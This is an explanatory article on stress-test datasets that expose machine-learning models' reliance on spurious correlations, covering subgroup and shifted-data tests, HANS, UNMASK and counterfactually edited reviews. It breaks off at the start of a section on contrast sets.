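# Stress-test datasets for machine learning: breaking spurious correlations with counterfactual and unusual inputs

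## What a random held-out test misses

A stress-test dataset is a set of test inputs that researchers choose or make to check one stated expectation about a machine-learning model. Usually the expectation is that the model does not depend on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, such as the background behind an animal or a word that appears in most favourable reviews. Some of these datasets contain edited or generated inputs, and others contain unusual real inputs.

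Developers usually measure a model with a random held-out test. They collect examples, each paired with its right answer (the label), and set some aside at random. They train the model on the rest, then count how often it gets the set-aside examples right. This test is very good at exposing a model that has only memorised its training examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the score as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same distribution as the training data. Deployed performance is how well the model does on the inputs it receives in actual use, in the proportions in which they occur. Stress-test datasets are needed because the guarantee does not cover distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data in use.

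### Cows on grass

Suppose a developer wants a model that detects cows in photographs. People mostly photograph cows in pastures, so say that 98% of the cow pictures in the collection show grass and 98% of the other pictures do not. The rule "answer *cow* whenever there is grass" is then right on 98% of the training pictures. It is also right on about 98% of the held-out pictures, because a random fifth of the collection has nearly the same mixture as the rest. A model that had learned what cows look like, but was wrong on 2% of pictures because the cow was tiny or half hidden, would get the same score. A larger random held-out set would not help, since it would only reproduce the same mixture more exactly.

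The association between grass and cows is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but may not hold in use. A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation is a shortcut. Grass is still real evidence for cows, and a model that will only ever see pasture photographs loses little by using it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls such associations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. Whether an association counts as spurious is therefore partly a judgement about the intended use, as *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) points out. For example, D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors draw on the skin around lesions they already think cancerous. In use, the classifier would see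 the lesion before any doctor had marked it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A network using any of these rules would pass a random held-out test. This one had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

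The cow example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged "cow" with 99% confidence in an alpine pasture. It gave no animal tag for one beach scene, and its most specific animal tag for another was "mammal".

Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, tested how well an image network recognizes objects outside their usual surroundings. They used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs whose annotations cover surroundings as well as objects. Of 445 test photographs containing a cow, 194 lacked the usual surroundings by their criterion. They tested an ordinarily trained network only on cows without the usual surroundings and the usual surroundings without cows. Their measure was the chance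 that the network gives a random picture with a cow a higher "cow" score than a random picture without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.935 for cows and 0.769 on the equivalent test for cars, so it could mostly find a cow off the grass but did a good deal worse with cars off the road. Cows on grass are a clear example of how surroundings can influence a network, but the strength of that influence varies a lot from object to object, and a random held-out score doesn't measure it.

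### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues studied underspecification, in which one training procedure can return many models that score alike on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They needed stress tests to tell such models apart. A stress test starts from an explicit statement of how the model should behave, and consists of inputs that could show the statement to be false. They describe three kinds of stress test: measuring accuracy by subgroup, measuring accuracy on shifted data, and comparing the model's behavior on matched inputs.

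Measuring accuracy by subgroup needs no new data. The tester splits an existing test set by some recorded feature and computes the accuracy of each part separately. *Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Daneshjou and colleagues that models for diagnosing malignant skin lesions did 10 to 15% worse on dark skin than on light, on the same ranking measure that Madras and Zemel used for cows. An overall average can hide such a gap. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that blond men make up 1% of the pictures in CelebA, a collection of face photographs that researchers often use for predicting hair colour. A classifier that got every blond man wrong and everybody else right would score 99%. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group, defined by label and cue, the model handles worst. In this example it would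 be zero. Testers can compute subgroup accuracy only if somebody thought of the relevant feature and recorded it.

To measure accuracy on shifted data, the tester draws test inputs from a source that differs from the training data in some specific way. Beery and colleagues did this with camera traps, the automatic cameras that biologists fix in place to record passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It got 19% wrong on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and 41% wrong on pictures from nine new sites in the same region, although the overall mixture of species was similar.

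Unfamiliar backgrounds don't explain the whole increase. A new site also brings different lighting and a different camera angle, and when the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error still rose from 8% to 20%. An error on an unusual picture may not come from the unusual part. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives two examples from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel using the surrounding water, but mistook a jaguar for a cheetah while using the animal itself.

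Comparing matched inputs avoids this difficulty by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took tweets addressed to airlines, swapped one place name for another (such as Canada for Cuba), and ran both versions through commercial services that rate text as positive or negative. The two ratings should agree, so the researchers didn't need to know whether a tweet was a complaint. Google's service failed on 20.8% of the tweets, Amazon's on 14.8% and Microsoft's on 7.0%. Because only the place name differed, it was responsible for these failures.

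### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

A swap like this is a counterfactual edit, which changes one aspect of an input and keeps the rest the same. Changing the place name doesn't change the right answer, so the model fails if its rating changes. Other edits do change the right answer, and the model fails if its prediction stays the same.

Another test by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how similar an edit that changes the right answer can be to one that doesn't. The test used two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing. If a tester replaces a person's name with another in both questions, the right answer stays the same. BERT failed in 11.8% of these cases and RoBERTa in 9.4%. If the tester replaces the name in only one question, the two no longer ask the same thing. BERT failed in 35.1% of these cases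 and RoBERTa in 30.1%. Both models had scored about 91% on the ordinary held-out test.

Veitch and colleagues give the answer-preserving requirement a formal statement. Let *z* be the value of the feature that should not matter, and let X(*z*) be the input as it would have been with that value and everything else unchanged. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

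A model that answers "positive" to every tweet never changes its answer when a tweet is edited. A test made up only of edits that preserve the correct answer can therefore make a poor model look good, so it matters to also include edits that change the correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated the problem with image classifiers that were mathematically guaranteed to keep the same answer when an image was changed slightly. They found changes within the guaranteed range that made people put the image in a different class, while the classifiers kept their original answer, which was now wrong.

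Both kinds of edit differ from an attack optimised against one model, in which the attacker searches for any small change that alters the model's answer without altering the correct one. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call this "almost the methodological opposite" of their own sets of test items, which they edited by hand, usually in ways that change the correct answer. They also made the edits without using any model, so that the items would not reflect one model's quirks.

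The meaning of a low score depends on how the test items were chosen. If a model makes any mistakes, a tester can collect them into a test on which the model scores zero. Bowman (2021) makes this argument in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* about test sets that people write against a live model, and adds that any sufficiently similar model should also do very badly on them, whatever its ability. A score of zero on such a set shows that the search for mistakes succeeded. A model's failure rate on place names is evidence of how it treats place names if nobody picked them with that model in mind.

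### From a stress-test score to accuracy in use

Divide the inputs that a model meets in use into ordinary ones, where the cue points to the right answer, and shortcut-breaking ones, where it does not. Let *p* be the share of shortcut-breaking inputs. Then

deployed accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + p × accuracy on shortcut-breaking inputs.

A model might get 95% of ordinary inputs right but only 40% of shortcut-breaking ones. If shortcut-breaking inputs make up 1% of the inputs in deployment, the model's overall accuracy is 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 40% = 94.45%, about half a percentage point below its accuracy on ordinary inputs. If they make up 20%, its overall accuracy is 84%.

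Suppose a second model scores 93% on ordinary inputs and 70% on shortcut-breaking ones. If *p* is the fraction of inputs that break the shortcut, the first model's accuracy in percent is 95 − 55*p* and the second's is 93 − 23*p*. The two are equal when 32*p* = 2, or *p* = 6.25%. Above that, the second model is more accurate.

| Share of shortcut-breaking inputs (p) | First model (95% / 40%) | Rival (93% / 70%) |
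|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.45% | 92.77% |
| 6.25% | 91.56% | 91.56% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 88.4% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 81.5% |

A random held-out test uses the same formula with *p* fixed at whatever share the collection happened to contain. The grass rule scores 100% on ordinary pictures and 0% on the rest, so its overall score is 98% when *p* is 2%. Liang and colleagues use the formula in the same way. They trained 500 models on each of several datasets to see how the two accuracies move together, using training data that were 90% majority group and 10% minority, and a shifted test that was half and half. Where the data contained a spurious correlation, the relation was strongly curved, and over part of the range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. Pairs like the two models above are therefore realistic, and a developer who picks by held-out score can end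 up with the wrong one.

The stress test measures the model's 40% accuracy on shortcut-breaking inputs, but it can't measure *p*, their share of inputs in actual use, because its designers chose how many to include (and often included nothing else). Estimating *p* requires a random sample of inputs from actual use. If that sample is labelled, the developer can also use it to measure average deployed accuracy without a stress test. But if *p* is 1%, a sample of 1,000 inputs contains about ten shortcut-breaking ones, too few to tell a model that gets 40% of them right from one that gets 70%. A stress test with 1,000 such inputs estimates that accuracy to within about three points either way.

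The formula also works only if the 40% figure holds in the new population. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that reweighting results from one population gives a correct estimate for another if, within each group, the model's outputs and the correct labels are distributed the same way in both populations. Images made by pasting cows onto beaches with image software may well not meet this condition.

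Which examples count as shortcut-breaking depends on the definition. Madras and Zemel tried two definitions on the same photographs. The first looked for missing surroundings, such as grass, and the second measured how far a picture's captions differed from typical captions for pictures of cows. Cows standing on pavement were unusual by the first definition and normal by the second. A picture of a giraffe with some white cows on the grass behind it was normal by the first and unusual by the second. The choice of definition also affected which training methods looked good. On their ranking measure, a method designed to protect the worst-off group beat ordinary training by an average of 0.046 under the first definition and 0.023 under the second.

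Some methods predict a model's accuracy on new data from its outputs alone, without labels. They often work tolerably, but they can't replace stress tests for spurious correlations. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they fail on data whose groups carry a strong spurious correlation, and Liang and colleagues found that one family of them systematically overestimates accuracy on such data.

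People use stress tests for two purposes, and the missing *p* matters to only one of them. One purpose is to find where a model breaks. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) ask for benchmarks that "find their breaking points", and give the example of a stop sign that is tilted, half covered, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer who wants drivers to ignore it. These cases are rare, but a single mistake can kill someone, so a developer has reason to care about the 40% even if *p* is tiny. Gardner and colleagues note that such tests have only negative predictive power, meaning that a failure shows something is wrong, but a pass does not show that the model handles untested inputs correctly.

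The other purpose is to estimate how well a model will do in use, or at least which of two models will do better. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what causes what in the data, the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest error in the training domain also has the lowest error of all such models in the new setting. This result helps with choosing a model, but not with estimating how accurate it will be.

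Vision-language models can do well on ordinary questions about images but poorly on questions where the image contains a misleading cue. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the 11,225 that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, such as answering "rainy" because a sunny scene contained an umbrella. To test this explanation, the researchers generated new images with and without each cue. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models. On the original images, the best of fifteen models got 37.9% right, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The same fifteen models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same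 sources.

This is strong evidence that these models followed misleading cues, because the generated pictures tie the errors to the cue. But it can't be used to estimate the inputs to the formula, because the set excludes questions with equally misleading cues that GPT-4o happened to answer correctly. The true share of questions with such cues, *p*, is therefore probably higher than 124 out of 55,911, or 0.2%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on them is probably higher than the 15.3% it scored on the final set. We can't tell from the benchmark how much higher either figure should be.

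## HANS: template sentences that defeat word matching

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It should answer *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if the premise leaves the matter open. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". Researchers use the task to measure language understanding, and by 2019 models did well on random held-out tests. HANS, a stress test from that year, gave strong evidence that several of these models were mostly checking whether the two sentences shared words.

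### Answering from the hypothesis alone

The right answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so a model that sees only the hypothesis, called a hypothesis-only baseline, should do no better than chance. In 2018 two teams, led by Adam Poliak and Suchin Gururangan, found that such a model can do far better, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen recount in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It picks up on annotation artifacts, patterns that people accidentally leave in a dataset when they write or label its examples.

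Negation is a good example. For MNLI, a widely used collection with 392,702 training pairs, paid online workers wrote hypotheses to fit each label. A person who has to contradict a sentence will often just add *not* or *never*. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found that, in a sample of MNLI with equal numbers of the three labels, 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions. A model can therefore beat the one-in-three chance rate on these pairs without reading the premise.

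Newer collections have the same problem. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for two simple classifiers that saw only the hypotheses from three Hebrew inference datasets. The better of the two scored 42%, 47% and 58%, compared with 33% for guessing.

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect a cue that depends on both sentences, though, and word overlap is a cue of that kind.

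### Three rules for matching words

A model that answers *entailment* whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise will correctly label the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It will also answer *entailment* if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong. McCoy and colleagues call this rule the lexical overlap heuristic and describe two narrower versions. They counted how often each rule gave the right answer in the MNLI training data.

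| Heuristic | Answers *entailment* when the hypothesis is | Example where it fails | MNLI pairs supporting it | MNLI pairs contradicting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
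| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the cases in the rows below it. The lexical overlap rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies, and the other two rules are right in about 95%. A model can learn little about word order even from the 261 exceptions, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" → "I care", and a model can handle those with a separate rule about negation.

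The exceptions make up 0.07% of MNLI, so a random held-out test of 10,000 pairs would contain about seven. A model could get all seven wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

The strict overlap rule covers only 0.6% of MNLI, so a model would gain little from learning it alone. A looser rule, which predicts entailment when a pair has more than half its words in common, is more useful. In Ravuru and Srivastava's sample, 54% of such pairs were entailments, and these entailments made up 39% of the total. A model that has learned to treat overlap as evidence will be most confident when the overlap is complete, as it is in HANS.

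### How the sentences were made

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates (sentence patterns with slots) for each heuristic, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", which produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" → "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all, and kept the three groups separate so that no lexical overlap pair would also fall under the subsequence or constituent heuristic.

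Two controls rule out simpler explanations for a right or wrong answer. First, the vocabulary consists of nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" because books don't read. Second, HANS uses only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction a template needs, because some pairs depend on knowing how a verb can be used. For example, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't imply "The doctor believed the lawyer".

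HANS has two labels, *entailment* and *non-entailment*, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. Testers count both *contradiction* and *neutral*, the other two MNLI labels, as *non-entailment*.

### Near-perfect on one half, near zero on the other

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The first ignores word order, the second reads words in sequence, the third receives a grammatical parse of each sentence, and the fourth is BERT, which had already learned from a large body of text. Guessing would give 50% in each HANS column.

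| Model | MNLI test | HANS, entailed pairs | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (no word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (sequence) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (parse tree) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT answered *entailment* for almost every pair in HANS. Because half the pairs are entailments, its average accuracy was about 55%, which can be mistaken for guessing. Reporting accuracy separately for entailment and non-entailment pairs prevents this misreading.

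BERT correctly rejected 39% of conjunction examples, such as inferring "The actor saw the doctor" from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", but 0% of subject-object swaps, such as inferring "The lawyer called the judge" from "The judge called the lawyer". BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, because Yoav Goldberg had found that the same model did well at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame MNLI, which rarely required that ability. They don't think the data explain everything, since the parse-tree model did better than ESIM on two of the three heuristics after training on the same pairs.

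The sentences are also hard for people. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% on MNLI pairs in an earlier study, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), which suggests that their mistakes didn't come from matching words.

### Adding HANS-like examples to training

MNLI may contain too few counterexamples, so McCoy and colleagues added some and retrained the models. They generated 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty templates as the HANS test set, with no pairs shared between the two. After retraining, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%).

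This could mean that BERT had learned to use sentence structure, or only that it had learned thirty templates. To find out, the researchers repeated the training with six templates left out at a time and tested BERT on the missing ones, and some of what it had learned carried over. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%, although the added data contained no swaps. On pairs like "Probably the artists saw the authors" → "The artists saw the authors", it rose from 8% to 84%.

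BERT failed on whichever kind of passive sentence was missing from the added training data. When the data included only passives that entail the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on the passives that don't. When it included only passives that don't entail the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on the ones that do, although it had got all of those right before the extra training. It had apparently learned to answer *yes* to every passive premise in the first case and *no* in the second.

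The researchers also tested BERT on a separate set of sentences about comparisons, with different vocabulary. With the extra training data, its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. So what BERT learned from the extra data did extend beyond the thirty templates, but much less than a score of 100% on HANS suggests.

Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Generalization in NLI Models*, argue that BERT already represents the differences needed to label HANS pairs correctly, but that its final layer misuses them. Their BERT models, trained on MNLI, got 32% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, though HANS scores vary a lot between training runs of the same model. They then fitted a new linear classifier to BERT's internal representations of the HANS pairs, and it separated the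 two labels with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 56% when the labels were shuffled.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because HANS has only thirty templates and each has a fixed label. A classifier fitted to HANS could score well by recognising the templates, without determining whether one sentence implies the other.

In their other, more informative experiment, they removed training pairs until all three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap, which left 235,000 pairs. BERT's overall accuracy on HANS barely changed, going from 65% to 64%. Its accuracy rose from 32% to 49% on non-entailed pairs but fell from 98% to 79% on entailed pairs. BERT answered *entailment* less often but was no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, which suggests that the overlap statistics weren't the main problem. Removing a misleading association doesn't by itself teach a model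 what to use instead, and MNLI has very few pairs from which it could learn that word order matters.

### Finding shortcuts automatically

HANS exists because somebody suspected word overlap and wrote templates to test for it. UNMASK is an attempt to automate both the suspicion and the test. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, starting from 5,000 training pairs:

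1. GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that might be associated with a label. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. This gave 625 candidates.
2. The program merges duplicates and repairs or discards faulty code, which left 172.
3. It tests whether each pattern is statistically associated with a label, then repeats the test on pairs that it had set aside. It merges patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten with the highest scores.
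4. It looks at pairs where a pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the trained model predicts that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed for both models.
5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer. The program then measures how much the trained model's probability for the associated label falls. A pattern counts as a shortcut that the model uses if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than three percentage points.

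Nine of the ten patterns met this standard on BERT and six did on RoBERTa. Removing overlaps of more than two words had the largest effect, lowering the probability of *entailment* by 15 points. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of *contradiction* by about 8 points. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these two models partly because researchers already knew about both shortcuts, so the experiment is mainly a check that the method works.

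The edits make this better evidence than a correlation, but they aren't perfect. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 rewritten pairs kept the right answer. Edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect can be larger than that of any one pattern. They can also remove too little. One hypothesis claimed that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may have the pagoda form, because no one knows the style. The rewrite said they "cannot" have it because the style is "unknown". Both words are still negative, and the code accepted them only because they weren't on its list.

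The only pattern that failed on both models paired *always*, *all* or *every* in the premise with *never*, *none* or *no* in the hypothesis. It had the strongest statistical association of the ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as a sign that models don't use every strong correlation. But removing it lowered the probability of *contradiction* by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the confirmed patterns did. With only 27 usable edits, the test may have been too small to confirm the effect.

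Finally, they retrained the models with less weight on pairs that the confirmed patterns could answer alone. With the best method, BERT's HANS score rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT had seen no HANS-like sentences, so its gain can't come from learning the templates. Its score is still far below the 100% it reached after training on such sentences, and accuracy on non-entailed subsequence pairs was still only 19%. Most of the gain did not require UNMASK. With a slightly different training method, BERT reached 60.5% in a single run using patterns from simple word counts, compared with 63.8% on average using UNMASK's patterns.

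### Newer models on HANS

Larger models are mostly sensitive to word order, but many still fail other parts of HANS. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Among those that did well on ordinary tests, the best scores were 98.9% on the lexical overlap part, 70% on subsequences and 71% on constituents. They also trained an 11-billion-parameter model on WANLI, a newer inference dataset that they considered better. It scored 78.3% on WANLI's test and did not do markedly worse on any part of HANS, which supports the view that the training data matter a great deal.

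Large models can still do poorly on HANS when they see few examples of the task. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples. The best model scored 98% on pairs from the same source as its training examples. On HANS it scored 67%, and the others scored between 51% and 62%. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B, a small recent model, scored 52.3% on HANS after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

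GPT-4o did much better without any examples, scoring 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025, *When Does Meaning Backfire?*). GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so they would probably score well above 82% on HANS.

Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made GPT-4o answer *non-entailment* more often. This raises scores on HANS, where the typical mistake is a wrong *entailment*, but lowers them elsewhere. A model can therefore score higher on HANS by answering *non-entailment* more often, without any improvement in understanding.

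Progress on HANS also doesn't reliably predict progress on other difficult inference tests. Boglioni and colleagues measured their models' accuracy throughout training on HANS and six other datasets from outside the training source. They subtracted the part of each score that ordinary accuracy would predict, then checked whether the remainders were correlated. For the same pair of datasets, the correlation could be positive in one model and negative in another.

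### Are template sentences too artificial?

Few people would write "The lawyer by the actor ran". If models fail only on sentences like that, the failure hardly matters in practice. Gupta and colleagues warn that datasets like this may not reflect typical shifts in data, such as a change of genre.

The same kind of failure occurs on natural text. MNLI itself contains "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" → "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", which a word-matching model gets wrong. *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023) built hard tests entirely from existing examples. One version kept the MNLI pairs that were hardest for a hypothesis-only model. A large RoBERTa model scored 90% on the ordinary test and 80% on these pairs. When Reif and Schwartz also removed such pairs from its training data, it scored 68%. They found tests of this kind about as difficult as HANS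 and similar handmade sets.

Word overlap also remains a useful cue in new datasets without templates. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, guessing from overlap alone had an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard set made afterwards. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that a 72-billion-parameter model did better on metaphorical sentences when the premise and hypothesis shared more wording. This is only a correlation, and pairs with similar wording may simply be easier.

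The advantage of templates over natural test sets is that the tester knows the shortcut will fail. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets often share shortcuts even when they come from different sources. A model can then do well on data that look new while still using the shortcut.

The stronger objection is that half the pairs in HANS break the overlap rule, but only 11% of the fully overlapping pairs in MNLI do. The original BERT got about 97% of entailed HANS pairs and 12% of non-entailed ones right. If those rates held for MNLI's fully overlapping pairs, it would get about 88% of them right (0.89 × 97% + 0.11 × 12%), compared with 55% on HANS. The true figure might be higher, since half of MNLI's exceptions involve negation, which BERT may handle differently. Accuracy would be much lower in an application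 that checks whether an edited contract still means the same thing, because moving a few words can change the meaning while nearly all the words still match.

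## Reviews and test questions edited by hand

Testers can get more natural material than the HANS templates by starting with text that people wrote for their own purposes and changing only enough to make a different answer correct. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to edit film reviews this way, making favourable ones unfavourable and the reverse. Researchers call the combined original and revised texts counterfactually augmented data.

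### Film reviews with the opinion reversed

The workers were told to revise each review so that the opposite verdict fit, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. One revision changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic". Another put sarcastic quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic". A third changed one of the "worst" scenes in a sports film to one of the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

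The researchers excluded the longest fifth of reviews from IMDb, a film website, and drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them favourable. Two workers revised each review. Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the opinion hadn't changed or the text was spam. They dropped 60 reviews that had no acceptable revision and kept one randomly chosen revision of each remaining review. That left 2,440 pairs, including 1,707 for training and 488 for testing. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it. The whole study, which included a similar set of edited inference pairs, cost $10,778.

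Editors can reverse a review's sentiment in many ways. When two editors revised the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed, and the overlap was even smaller in long reviews.

The table gives accuracy on original reviews, then on revised ones. The SVM is a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads a review forwards and backwards.

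| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| Both together (3,414) | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |

After training on the original reviews, the SVM and the Bi-LSTM did little better than guessing on the revised ones, while BERT lost only about five points. The revised reviews must have regularities of their own, because the Bi-LSTM trained on them scored only 62.5% on the originals. A model that had learned from the revisions how people express opinions should also do well on originals. The low scores on revisions therefore don't establish that the revised reviews are a purer test of whether a model understands opinions.

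Editing can reverse a spurious correlation without removing it, because editors leave some words alone. Suppose 70% of reviews containing "horror" are unfavourable. The editors reverse every verdict but keep the word, since genre isn't an opinion, so 70% of the revised reviews containing "horror" are favourable. The word is as strong a cue as before, but for the opposite verdict. The SVM gave "horror" a large weight whether it was trained on the original or the revised reviews. Another word-counting model, trained on 19,000 original reviews, scored 42.8% on revised ones, which is worse than guessing.

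The edited inference pairs show the same reversal almost exactly. They come from SNLI, an older collection similar to MNLI. Workers rewrote each pair's premise twice, once for each of the two wrong labels, and left the hypothesis unchanged. A model that sees only the hypothesis must therefore give all three versions the same answer. If that answer is right for the original, it is wrong for both revisions. Otherwise, it is right for exactly one of them. One such model got 69% of ordinary SNLI pairs right, so it should score about 31% ÷ 2 = 15.5% on the revisions, and it scored 15.4%.

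The words that editors add also follow a pattern, with "great", "best" or "amazing" often inserted to make a review favourable. The SVM scored 91.2% when trained and tested on revisions, compared with 80.0% when trained and tested on originals, so single words probably indicate the verdict more often in edited text.

Training on both sets together removes the "horror" cue, because the word then appears equally often with each verdict. But a model might instead learn to recognise edited text and apply different rules to it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested whether models could be trained to tell originals from revisions. BERT classified 77.3% of reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On the inference pairs, it was at best slightly more accurate than always choosing the more common answer. So for reviews, high scores on both originals and revisions don't prove that a model has stopped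 using genre.

Reviews from other sources are better evidence because nobody edited them. The next table shows how many percentage points each model gained from training on the mixed set instead of the same number of originals. ELMo, like BERT, is a network already trained on a large body of text.

| Model | Revised film reviews | Amazon reviews | Tweets | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word counts) | +43.0 | +15.7 | +9.3 | +12.1 |
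| SVM (word counts) | +33.0 | +2.4 | +5.3 | +5.8 |
| Bi-LSTM | +32.4 | +16.8 | +13.4 | +8.2 |
| ELMo | +30.9 | −0.7 | +0.5 | +5.2 |
| BERT | +9.0 | +5.1 | +3.6 | +4.1 |

Models that improved on the stress test also improved on natural text in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but a larger gain on the stress test did not reliably mean a larger gain on natural text. ELMo gained 31 points on revised reviews and almost nothing on Amazon reviews or tweets, while BERT gained 9 points on revised reviews, about 5 on Amazon reviews and 4 on tweets.

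### Contrast sets

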